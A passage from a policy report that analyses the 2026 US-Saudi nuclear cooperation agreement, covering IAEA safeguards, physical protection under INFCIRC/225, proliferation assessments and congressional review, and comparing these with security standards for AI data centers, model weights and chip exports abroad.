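The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol in 1997. The United States long pushed for every country to adopt such a protocol (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require one, but 144 states and Euratom have ratified protocols.

A country with an Additional Protocol must declare much more to the IAEA than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, trade in specialized equipment and its fuel cycle plans for the next ten years. A centrifuge workshop may contain no uranium, so inspectors working under comprehensive safeguards alone could miss it.

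Inspectors also get access to more places. They can visit any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. If the agency has a question about a place the country never declared, it can ask to visit. The country may protect secrets unrelated to the question, for example by covering equipment. If it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

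The protocol's third addition lets inspectors collect dust, soil or water at locations they choose, because enriching uranium or separating plutonium leaves microscopic particles that survive cleaning. The protocol also allows sampling across wide areas, but only after the Board approves the method.

For a country with comprehensive safeguards alone, the IAEA concludes that *declared* nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. If the country also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually conclude that *all* of its nuclear material did, because it has looked for undeclared activity and found no sign of any.

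Iran shows how much the extra powers in the Additional Protocol can do. Iran applied the protocol from 2016 to 2021, and in 2019 and 2020 inspectors took samples at three places Iran had not declared and found particles of processed uranium. Iran refused access to two of the three for months, but the protocol gave the agency a legal right to insist on access, and in this case Iran gave way.

### The US-Saudi safeguards agreement

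Saudi Arabia has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, but a "small quantities protocol", for countries with almost no nuclear material, suspended most of its inspection provisions. The kingdom gave up that protocol at the end of 2024, according to an IAEA statement published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. It has never adopted an Additional Protocol. Whether it would implement one was among three sets of issues that had repeatedly stalled talks with Washington since 2009, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

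Earlier administrations treated the Additional Protocol as a condition of any deal. By May 2026 the State Department had told Senator Edward Markey that the Saudi pact required only a "bilateral safeguards agreement", according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026). The two governments signed that agreement in July alongside the 123 agreement. It must be in force before any joint nuclear work begins.

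The IAEA carries out the inspections, but only at "covered sites". All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and associated research under the 123 agreement must take place at these sites. Saudi Arabia must give the agency a list of the sites, describe the buildings and their contents, and report its imports of American nuclear material and technology. It must also supply a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. The first declarations are due within 180 days, with annual updates.

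Inspectors may visit any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site, and they may take environmental samples there. If a visit does not settle a question, the two governments agree to "immediately consult with the Agency" on how to resolve it. The text does not require Saudi Arabia to open any other location.

Many of these terms, including the notice periods and the 180-day deadline, match the Additional Protocol. The main difference is the territory they cover.

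| | Comprehensive safeguards | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also mines, research, equipment makers, trade and ten-year plans | Many of the same items, mostly tied to work under the 123 agreement |
| Usual notice | One week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material | 24 hours, or 2 hours on site | 24 hours, or 2 hours on site, at covered sites |
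| Undeclared places | Special inspection, which North Korea refused | Access on request to resolve a question | Consultation |
| Environmental samples | Where inspectors already have access | Also at other locations the IAEA chooses | At covered sites |

The bilateral agreement supplements the 2009 agreement, so the IAEA could still request a special inspection elsewhere in Saudi Arabia. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute, correctly stresses that the new agreement would not authorize access to undeclared sites. The history of special inspections suggests that the IAEA's existing power to request them would not make up for this.

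The IAEA needs its Board's approval to take on the job. The two governments made their formal request in October, according to Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026), and the Board had the text when it met on November 18.

### Whether it is enough

In its November 2025 report to Congress, the administration argued that American companies would be at the center of the Saudi program, and that their involvement, together with IAEA safeguards where sensitive cooperation takes place, would provide sufficient verification (summarized in an earlier brief, FDD 2026). PBS quoted the report's promise of oversight for the "most proliferation-sensitive areas of potential nuclear cooperation". The proliferation assessment also includes a commercial argument, that buying from the United States would keep Saudi Arabia from buying from Russia or China.

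Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, has given the plan useful support. In September he said that the agency would have powers "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In November he called the outcome "very satisfactory", while conceding that the protocol provides more access. The Jerusalem Post points out that Grossi is also running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His comparison with the Additional Protocol holds for enrichment, conversion and reprocessing at the sites the agreement covers.

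The Arms Control Association objects that the agreement guards against the wrong danger. The proliferation assessment promises "added confidence against the possible diversion of material", meaning material taken from known plants, but Iraq built its program beside the known plants. Uranium that Saudi Arabia mines and mills on its own would apparently fall outside the agreement, and the IAEA might learn nothing about past work of that kind. The assessment mentions reports of an undeclared site near al Uyaynah, on which Saudi Arabia declined to comment. The association stresses that there is no evidence of illicit Saudi activity, but argues that the IAEA would be poorly placed to find any.

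The two sides mostly agree on what the text does but differ over which route to a bomb deserves the most attention. If Saudi Arabia wanted enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a secret centrifuge plant would do less than a quarter as much work starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent as from natural uranium. The quickest route would therefore begin with enriched uranium taken from a covered site, where short-notice inspections should give a fair chance of catching the theft. The slower route needs about six tons of natural uranium and a hidden plant. Saudi ore may be too costly to mine for reactor fuel, but a weapons program could afford six tons, and the agreement gives inspectors little help in finding the ore or the plant.

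American companies might notice undeclared activity, but they would have no duty to search the country and good commercial reasons to avoid a quarrel with their customer. The agreement might also not cover a declared plant. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years if the joint study does not support an American-built plant. The Arms Control Association presumes that such a plant would be outside the bilateral agreement and so subject only to ordinary comprehensive safeguards.

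The choice also affects other sellers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules, agreed in 2011 that members should supply enrichment or reprocessing technology only to countries with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. The guidelines are nonbinding, and "pending this", a buyer without an Additional Protocol may rely on other appropriate, Board-approved safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA, including a regional system. The regional wording suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants.

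Washington could argue that the Saudi agreement qualifies once the Board approves it. That argument is weak because the word "pending" implies that a protocol is on its way. Saudi Arabia has not promised one, and Grossi has said only that "perhaps this will be the case in the future". The proliferation assessment does not address this problem. The rule would apply if the United States transferred enrichment technology, which it has not yet agreed to do. Russia and China also belong to the group, and neither has supplied such technology to Saudi Arabia.

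## Physical protection of nuclear material and security for AI data centers abroad

IAEA inspectors check whether a government has diverted nuclear material, but the host country is responsible for protecting it from thieves and saboteurs. Condition 6 requires a partner to protect the material adequately, and American officials judge adequacy against an IAEA document called INFCIRC/225.

### Three categories of material

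INFCIRC/225 contains the IAEA's recommendations for protecting nuclear material and plants. The agency published Revision 5, the version American export rules use, in January 2011. The recommended protection rises with the amount of material in one place and with how easily a thief could make a bomb from it. For fresh material, meaning material that has not been in a reactor, the thresholds are:

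| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g but less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent | – | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg but less than 10 kg |
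| Uranium enriched to less than 10 percent | – | – | 10 kg or more |

The uranium figures include only uranium-235. Category I begins at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth of its significant quantity for highly enriched uranium. These lower thresholds make sense for theft because a thief could collect bomb material from several places.

Fuel for the one-gigawatt reactor described earlier would change categories as it moved through the fuel cycle. A year's supply of fresh fuel contains roughly 900 kilograms of uranium-235 but is in Category III because a thief would still have to enrich it. Spent fuel is in Category II. If a reprocessing plant separated the 200 kilograms of plutonium in that fuel, the plant would hold a hundred times the Category I threshold. The Saudi agreement's upper limit for enrichment, 20 percent, is also a category boundary. Uranium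 enriched to exactly that level falls just outside condition 8 but would need Category I protection once a site held 25 kilograms of it.

Category III material belongs in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs a protected area with a physical barrier and intrusion detection. Category I material also needs an inner area, with a strongroom for stored material, and a response force able to stop an armed attack.

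Fuel that started in Category I or II may also drop one level while it gives off more than 100 rads an hour at one meter, enough to deliver a probably lethal dose in about five hours. The radiation fades over the years, and the fuel then returns to its original category. Old research reactor fuel can therefore become easier to steal in storage.

### From recommendation to obligation

The IAEA cannot make any country follow INFCIRC/225. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, binds its members, but its protection levels originally covered only international transport. The NRC copied those levels word for word into its own rules. A 2005 amendment extended the convention to nuclear material in use, storage and transport within a country, and to the sabotage of nuclear plants. The United States ratified the amendment in 2015, according to Nuclear Engineering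 International, and it took effect in 2016. The convention gives members no right to check each other's security. A government can invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts, as the United States did in 2013 and 2024, but the team only gives advice.

Under the export regulation in eCFR's *Physical security standards*, countries that buy from the United States must provide protection at least comparable to the recommendations in Revision 5. The NRC relies on written assurances from the buyer's government and on information from visits, exchanges and other sources. It judges the country as a whole, so a country can receive a satisfactory finding despite having a poorly guarded site. The NRC keeps that judgment under review. An NRC official told GAO in 2015 that the current revision also applies to material exported under an older one, so a buyer's duties can grow after delivery.

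### What American visitors found

U.S. teams have visited foreign sites since 1974 to compare their security with the IAEA guidelines. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) analyzed the teams' 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. Sites met the guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. On the other seven, the team could not assess the site or U.S. agencies lacked the paperwork. These figures count visits, not sites, and the agencies gave priority to places with the most dangerous material and to known problems, so the results do not show how secure a typical site was.

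In 13 of the 21 cases where a site fell short, a team took at least five years to return. The agencies aimed to visit every country with Category I amounts of American material once every five years. GAO estimated that they had met this goal for two countries since 1987 and missed it for 21. It also found 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of highly enriched uranium but had never been visited.

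None of the 27 agreements then in force gave the United States a right to verify a partner's security. Most provided for consultations, so U.S. officials had to ask for access. They were most successful when the partner wanted something, and in two cases after 2000 a team gained access to a site after the partner had applied for more highly enriched uranium. The visits could improve security. After one of them, a country began building a 12-foot fence and posted an armed guard outside the building that held Category I material. But the supervisor of a research reactor in another country rejected a team's findings, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty.

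The agencies knew even less about where American material was. In 1992 Congress gave the NRC 90 days to account for all the highly enriched uranium the United States had exported. The NRC verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or about 7 percent. Partners' figures matched American estimates in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight cases partners did not reply in time. The unverified uranium was not necessarily missing, but GAO found no sign that anyone had finished the accounting in the 18 years since.

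As of 2011, the United States compared nuclear material inventories annually with only five partners. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which covered 27 countries, was one page. The IAEA could not provide the missing information, because it does not track which supplier's conditions apply to a batch of material and keeps each country's data confidential.

The Energy and State Departments and the NRC generally rejected GAO's recommendations. They argued that IAEA safeguards already helped track the material, that a full inventory was impractical, and that partners might demand matching access to American sites. GAO agreed that the risk of reciprocal demands deserved care, but replied that nobody had analyzed the costs and that safeguards detect diversion by a government but do not prevent theft. The Energy Department's best evidence was that nobody had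 stolen American material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two rods of low-enriched uranium fuel disappeared. That record is reassuring, but less so without a full inventory, because a loss could go unnoticed.

### What has changed since 2011

The agencies later did some of what they had rejected. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), the Energy Department finished an inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in June 2013 and found more than 13,000 kilograms. Between April 2009 and March 2015, teams assessed 43 sites, and 32 of them, about three-quarters, met the guidelines on the first visit. In the earlier review, just over half of the visits with a known result met them. GAO called this an improvement, though the two reviews overlap by almost two years and the earlier figure counts visits rather than sites. Teams had also visited all seven countries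 that GAO identified as still holding Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium.

The agencies still had no inventory of separated plutonium subject to American conditions, although an Energy Department program planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016. Eleven sites with more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium had gone over 20 years without a visit. The department answered that some partners had delayed or refused access, but GAO was not convinced that the department had asked for access to every site.

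Recent budget requests would narrow the government's work on nuclear security abroad. For fiscal year 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) proposed to shift away from security upgrades at lower-consequence research reactors and to have partners pay more of the cost. It asked for $62.9 million for its international nuclear security program, and Congress provided $86.0 million. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $61.0 million, 29 percent less than Congress provided for 2026. Concentrating on the most dangerous material is a reasonable use of a small budget, but the program also works with partners to prevent theft and sabotage. The department says it wants to raise security standards in countries starting nuclear power programs, where the work is likely to grow.

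### What Washington asks of data centers abroad

Foreign AI data centers have no common security standard like INFCIRC/225. The closest American equivalents have come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of advanced AI chips. In September 2024, BIS extended its validated end-user program, which approves trusted foreign buyers in advance, to data centers, so that approved operators could receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security, their customers and their suppliers, and had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. BIS judged each application individually and did not publish graded security levels.

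The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further by tying advance approval for large operators to written standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chains. The cybersecurity standard drew on FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls that American agencies use for cloud services handling unclassified data. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

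Security terms also come from individual deals. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and an assurance agreement that the two companies had developed in consultation with the U.S. and UAE governments. Reuters reported the following month that Microsoft could enforce G42's promises by seeking damages through arbitration in London. This left enforcement to a company with a financial stake in the partnership.

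Axios reported in December 2024 that a U.S. export license for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the Emirates required the company to keep out personnel from countries under American arms embargoes and anyone on BIS's Entity List of restricted foreign parties. The restrictions also covered people physically in China and anyone working for an organization headquartered there. These terms deal mainly with who may use or enter the site, a subject that takes up much less space in the nuclear guidelines.

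When the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, it imposed strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish those requirements. Export control law generally keeps license information confidential unless the government decides that release is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore cannot ask whether a data center in the Gulf meets its requirements the way they can ask whether a reactor site meets INFCIRC/225, which is public.

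### Security levels for model weights

A data center can hold something more valuable to a thief than its chips. Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research institute RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

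| Level | Attacker the defenses should usually stop | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
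| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The RAND team judged that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Companies have since used these levels in their own policies. In 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL4 for models able to automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The standard is meant to stop most attackers, but not state programs that specifically target the company. In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers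 serving the American military and intelligence agencies, not chip buyers abroad.

Limiting outgoing traffic is useful because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send in under 15 minutes. A data center producing a million word fragments a second sends out only about four megabytes of text a second. If the operator capped traffic near that rate, copying the weights would take about three days, and longer if the thief tried to hide the copying among normal traffic. The delay gives defenders time to notice, which is also the purpose of the IAEA's timeliness goals.

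### What the nuclear model would add

Graded categories would carry over fairly well to AI data centers, but they would have to cover both chips and model weights. The risk from stolen chips depends mainly on quantity. A few processors add little to a rival's computing power, while thousands add a good deal, so no small number of chips is equivalent to the two kilograms of plutonium that put a site in Category I. Quantity hardly matters for weights, because a thief needs only one complete copy. A sensible scheme might therefore grade a site by the number of its chips and, separately, by the most capable model it stores. A large data center that ran only freely downloadable models would need guards and an accurate count of its chips, but it would have no secret weights to protect. A small one holding a leading company's unreleased model might need SL4.

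The validated end-user program began with stronger terms for outside visits than the nuclear agreements. Its applicants had to accept on-site reviews, whereas GAO found no 123 agreement with an explicit right to verify physical security. But a company's consent does not bind its government, so an agreement between governments would also need to secure entry for the inspectors. It should probably also set a schedule for visits, since the agencies in charge of nuclear visits missed their own five-year goal for 21 countries, which nothing obliged them to meet. Demands for matching access should cause less trouble than in nuclear trade because advanced AI chips mostly move from American companies to foreign buyers. In nuclear trade, the Energy Department worried about reporting on hundreds of American facilities that held Australian material.

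Inspectors at a data center would need different skills from those at a reactor, where a team can judge much of the security from the fences, alarms and guards. A badly configured server or a stolen password could let someone copy the model weights over the network without entering the building, and a setting that was safe on the day of the visit could change the next day. Inspectors would have to test the defenses by trying to break in, and would need continuous access to security records between visits.

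A common standard would give companies the same target in every country and let Congress and outside experts judge whether a deal met it. If it worked like the NRC rule, security for chips delivered under an early version would have to meet later versions too. An AI security standard would need much more frequent updates than the nuclear one, because hackers find new methods every month. The IAEA published Revision 4 of its guidelines in 1999 and Revision 5 in 2011, and the NRC adopted the new text in 2014.

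Protecting model weights differs from guarding nuclear material in ways that no standard would remove. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that accountants may notice, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the only evidence is in the records of who opened the file and what left the network. The United States has also brought home more than 1,240 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from two dozen partners, but nobody can recover stolen weights this way because the thief may have copied them many times. Weights do lose much of their value as better models appear, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. This loss of value limits the harm from commercial theft, but does much less to limit the harm if the model can help design a weapon.

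Renting computing power from abroad has no real nuclear counterpart. BIS has long treated such rentals as a service rather than an export of the chip, so limits on remote customers have mostly come from license terms such as those reported for Microsoft. A well-guarded data center could still serve a Chinese military laboratory that rents through a front company. Security terms for data centers therefore need to cover customer identity checks and records of large computing jobs, neither of which appears in INFCIRC/225.

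Reactor fuel has to be in the reactor, but a user in Riyadh can get answers over the same networks from a model whose weights never leave Virginia. Washington could therefore allow large chip exports while keeping the most dangerous weights at home, at least until a foreign site proved it could protect them. Host governments might object, because many want their own data centers so that another country cannot cut off their access to AI.

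## The proliferation assessment, and what one for a chip deal would contain

The President must send Congress the State Department's proliferation assessment with each 123 agreement. The main text is public, and a classified annex goes to Congress. No comparable document accompanies a large sale of AI chips.

### Who writes it and who has a say

The State Department negotiates the agreement and writes the assessment, which by law must explain how the agreement meets the Atomic Energy Act's nonproliferation requirements. According to GAO's *2010 Resubmission of the U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2010), the department usually also describes the partner's nuclear energy program, its nonproliferation policies and its relations with countries of concern. The department must judge whether safeguards and other controls would keep American help out of military programs. That judgment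 is harder than checking the text against the nine conditions, because it depends on what the partner wants and how easily the partner could cheat.

The Department of Energy must concur, and the State Department must consult the NRC. The State Department also prepares the annex, which summarizes relevant classified information. It consults the Director of National Intelligence, whose office passes drafts to the CIA and other agencies. The Defense Department has no role under the law but reviews the papers by custom.

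The President then makes the required finding that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to American security. The Act does not define "unreasonable", and a President can reverse the finding. George W. Bush made it for an agreement with Russia in May 2008. He declared it no longer effective that September, after Russian forces fought in Georgia, and this ended the congressional review. Barack Obama resubmitted the agreement in 2010, citing Russian cooperation on Iran. Both Presidents were responding to Russia's behavior, not to whether the text met the nine conditions.

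### The Saudi assessment

President Trump made his finding on the Saudi agreement on July 16, 2026 (Office of the Federal Register, *Presidential Determination on the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation*, 2026). The two energy ministers signed the agreement over the following week. On August 24 the administration sent Congress the agreement, the proliferation assessment and the bilateral safeguards agreement, along with a classified assessment and two confidential side letters. The public papers make up House Document 119-191.

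The State Department's finding that the agreement meets all nine conditions was expected because a spokesperson had said in May that the draft contained every term required by law, according to The Star. But the decision on enrichment must wait for the joint study, so the department assessed the agreement before anyone had chosen the technology, operator or site. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) criticizes the administration for never explaining how the agreement reduces the risks of supporting Saudi enrichment.

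Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, reads the agreement more favorably in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026). He points out that the study must consider the risk of proliferation as well as the economics. The study also covers conversion, the step that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. Nephew adds that the agreement bars transfers of restricted data, which he considers a firm legal barrier to teaching Saudi engineers how enrichment works. That barrier is incomplete because the agreement provides for talks on transferring sensitive nuclear technology, which the Act defines as information *other than* restricted data.

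The department responded to the crown prince's promise to match an Iranian bomb by acknowledging "concerning public statements" and citing the kingdom's repeated commitments to peaceful use and the Nonproliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association sees no reason to find those commitments more credible than the threats, which other Saudi officials have repeated. In 2022 the Saudi foreign minister said that if Iran got an operational nuclear weapon, "all bets are off". The treaty commitments are a weak answer because the threat concerns what Saudi Arabia would do if circumstances changed. A fuller answer would have included estimates of how likely Iran is to build a bomb and how quickly Saudi Arabia could follow using the plants this agreement might provide. A month after the assessment reached Congress, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies believe the Saudis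 have not ruled out developing nuclear weapons.

The department was more candid about Saudi law, writing that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". This weakens condition 5, under which Saudi Arabia promises not to pass on American supplies without consent. Even if the government makes that promise in good faith, it may lack the laws to stop a private company from passing them on.

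The assessment records Saudi Arabia's denial that it cooperated with China on a plant that turns ore into uranium concentrate, and the refusal to comment on al Uyaynah. Neither response settles whether the reports of hidden work are true.

FDD also criticizes the department for not considering whether Turkey, Egypt or the United Arab Emirates would want enrichment or reprocessing too, and for not explaining how Washington could restrain Iranian enrichment after allowing it in a rival country. The Emirates are the most pressing case because they gave up both technologies in their own agreement. FDD questions the argument that American cooperation will keep Saudi Arabia away from Russian and Chinese suppliers, since there is no public evidence that either country offered it enrichment or conversion. The Arms Control Association says the department did not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia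 refuses an Additional Protocol.

### Section 1264 and the report of November 2025

Section 1264 of the fiscal year 2020 defense act bars the President from submitting a proliferation assessment for an agreement with a partner that has no Additional Protocol. This delays the agreement, because the congressional review cannot begin without the assessment.

The President can lift the block without a vote in Congress by sending the foreign affairs and armed services committees of both houses a report justifying the agreement and waiting 90 days. The law does not require the President to publish the report.

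According to Just Security, the Saudi agreement was the first to need this route, because every country to conclude an agreement since 2020 had signed an Additional Protocol. The two governments announced on November 18, 2025 that they had finished negotiating, and the administration filed its report later that month. The Arms Control Association inferred from the report's existence that Washington had dropped its demand for the protocol. Journalists described the contents in February 2026, and a May brief from the Congressional Research Service (2026) still relied on published excerpts. The administration wrote in the report that it hoped to conclude about 20 nuclear deals worldwide, according to PBS.

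The 90 days ran out in late February, but the administration did not submit the agreement until late August, so the waiting period caused little or no delay. The provision gave the committees nine months' notice of the agreement's most disputed omission but did not change the terms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department wrote the assessment, had supported stricter terms as a senator, when he co-wrote a bill to require Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing.

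### Informing Congress or defending a decision

The best evidence that the assessments merely justify decisions comes from the Russian agreement. In 2010 the State Department gave the Pentagon 12 days to review the papers, then cut the time to eight. Comments requested by email on the morning of April 16 were due at two o'clock that afternoon. The drafts had blank spaces and placeholder text, and the military command responsible for Russia could not reply in time. Defense officials told GAO that the outcome seemed predetermined, though their department concurred.

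The first attempt had gone little better. GAO's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Agreement* (2009) reports that the NRC's commissioners voted unanimously for the agreement in April 2008 after reading what they thought was the final classified annex. It was a draft, and the State Department later added substantial new text and deleted other material. The department maintained that the changes would not have altered the vote, and the commissioners chose not to vote again. Intelligence officials said they had fewer than ten working days to check a poorly sourced draft, enough time for technical corrections but not for deeper analysis. The department wanted the agreement to take effect before Congress adjourned.

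The department adopted written procedures in August 2010. GAO noted that they still had no formal way to resolve disagreements between agencies and did not let the intelligence agencies see the final annex before it went to Congress. Representative Brad Sherman, a Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has made a similar complaint about the Saudi papers. He wrote in *Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal Opening the Door* (2026) that the agreement's classified portion has a blank page labeled "to be filled in later".

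Even so, the assessments do inform Congress. The Saudi assessment publicly documented the gap in export controls, and opponents have used its account of the crown prince's statements against the agreement. In 2008 the NRC's staff learned of sensitive issues only from the classified annex, although the NRC would later have to license exports to Russia. Preparing the annex exposed this failure to share information.

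Congress learns very little from the assessment's conclusion. The State Department writes the assessment for an agreement that it negotiated and the President has approved, so a favorable conclusion is almost guaranteed. A damaging draft might still stop a deal inside the government, but outsiders would never hear of it. The facts in the assessment are more useful to Congress because opponents of the agreement can check them and draw other conclusions. They would be more useful still if the Act required the assessment to answer specific questions and let agencies attach their dissents.

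### What a chip assessment would have to cover

The Commerce Department's approval for Humain covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A public assessment of a deal like this would need to answer at least five questions.

**Could the chips end up somewhere else?** Nvidia's standard rack for these chips holds 72 of them and weighs more than a ton, so 35,000 would fill nearly 490 racks. Installed racks are hard to steal unnoticed. Diversion is easier before delivery, through a false buyer or a dishonest shipper. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false labels and shipping papers. An assessment should therefore examine who owns the buyer and who handles the freight, and say how often inspectors will count the chips. If they could account for only 99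 percent of 35,000 chips, 350 would be unaccounted for, enough to fill about five racks.

**Who could use them remotely?** A barred Chinese company that rented 5 percent of the same 35,000 chips through a front company for a year would get about 15 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on older Nvidia chips for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024. Renting a small share of a large site could therefore matter more than stealing a few racks. The assessment should cover how the operator will check its customers and whether American officials can see its records.

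The risk that someone could steal model weights depends on which models the site holds, and that can change long after the chips arrive. The assessment could compare the site's security with RAND's security levels and state which attackers the site could stop. The operator would then need a new review before storing a more capable unreleased model. Specific weaknesses should appear only in a classified annex.

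**What military uses would the deal allow?** Condition 3 bars all military use of nuclear exports, but the US government might want an ally's armed forces to use American chips. The assessment would have to state which uses the deal permits and examine the partner's military ties with other countries. Saudi Arabia, for example, owns Chinese ballistic missiles and, according to media reports, makes missiles with Chinese support. The assessment would need to cover whether engineers in that program, or their Chinese colleagues, could use Humain's data centers.

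**Can the partner enforce export controls?** The nuclear assessment already covers part of this question for Saudi Arabia. American rules still apply to the chips after delivery, but American agents cannot raid a warehouse in Riyadh. Enforcement there depends on local laws against illegal re-export, customs officers who enforce them and a government willing to prosecute a well-connected company.

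Officials would also have to compare the deal with what would happen without it. If they argue that the partner would otherwise buy Chinese chips, they should show that Chinese suppliers could deliver enough of them, as FDD's objection to the Saudi assessment suggests. They would need to update a chip assessment every year or two. The State Department wrote one assessment for a 30-year Saudi nuclear agreement, but an AI site's hardware, customers and models will change many times in 30 years.

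### What existing reviews cover

American officials already examine parts of these questions, mostly in private:

| Question | Existing review | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | License reviews and BIS end-use checks | Yearly totals of checks |
| Remote use | License terms, where BIS includes them | Terms that companies or journalists reveal |
| Theft of weights | Security terms in licenses and companies' own policies | Company policies, but rarely test results |
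| Military use | Screening of buyers and users | Lists of restricted parties |
| Partner's export controls | Nuclear assessments, for 123 partners only | The unclassified text |

Chip license review is in one respect better organized than the nuclear process GAO examined. The State, Defense and Energy Departments can review applications, and an agency that disagrees can appeal through senior committees and ultimately to the President. But each review covers one transaction and usually stays confidential, and nobody has to combine the results into a public judgment about a country.

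Companies have fair reasons for some of this secrecy, since a license file can contain prices and customers' names. But the government publishes notices of major arms sales that describe the sensitive technology involved, and an assessment for chips could do much the same. The public text could give the number of chips, the security standard, the rules on remote customers and the state of the partner's laws. The annex could give Congress the names of suspect customers and any intelligence about them.

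## How Congress reviews an agreement

The 90-day review begins once the President has sent Congress the agreement and the proliferation assessment. The agreement may take effect when the review ends, unless Congress has blocked it.

### Thirty days and sixty days

For the first 30 days, the administration consults the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee on whether the terms satisfy the Atomic Energy Act. The whole Congress then has a further 60 days to review the agreement. The statute (reprinted on govinfo) describes a separate submission for each period. In practice, according to Kerr and Nikitin, Presidents send everything at the start, and the 60 days usually follow the 30 without a break.

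Since 2008 the President has also had to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" about negotiations. Zengerle reports that President Trump's announcement of the Saudi deal in July still surprised members of Congress, although the administration had filed its report on the missing Additional Protocol eight months earlier.

When the 60-day period opens, congressional leaders must introduce a joint resolution on the agreement in each chamber, even if nobody objects. The Act supplies the wording, a single sentence stating that Congress "does" or "does not" favor the agreement. An index to the Congressional Record, govinfo's *Atomic Energy Act*, lists matching House and Senate resolutions to approve the agreement with the United Arab Emirates, both dated July 13, 2009. Voting them down would not have stopped the agreement, because an ordinary agreement does not need Congress's approval.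 To block one, opponents must pass a resolution with the negative wording, which they can introduce themselves.

If a committee does not act on a resolution within 45 days of its introduction, it loses control of that resolution and any other on the same agreement, so a hostile chairman cannot keep the resolution from the floor by refusing to act. Any senator may then move to take up the resolution, and opponents cannot filibuster the motion. Debate on the resolution lasts no more than ten hours, senators may not offer amendments, and a simple majority decides.

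The House minority has no such right. The Rules Committee, which the majority controls, may propose terms for a quick vote but does not have to, so a House resolution can leave the Foreign Affairs Committee after 45 days and still never reach the floor. This is why the minority usually contests an agreement in the Senate.

The Act also requires both committees to hold hearings during the 60 days and to recommend approval or disapproval, but there is no consequence if they don't. On November 30, with about two weeks of the Saudi review apparently left, the Arms Control Association complained that Congress had held no public hearings. If the committees ask, the State, Energy and Defense Departments and the NRC must promptly give their views on whether the agreement's safeguards are adequate.

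### Why an agreement takes effect by default

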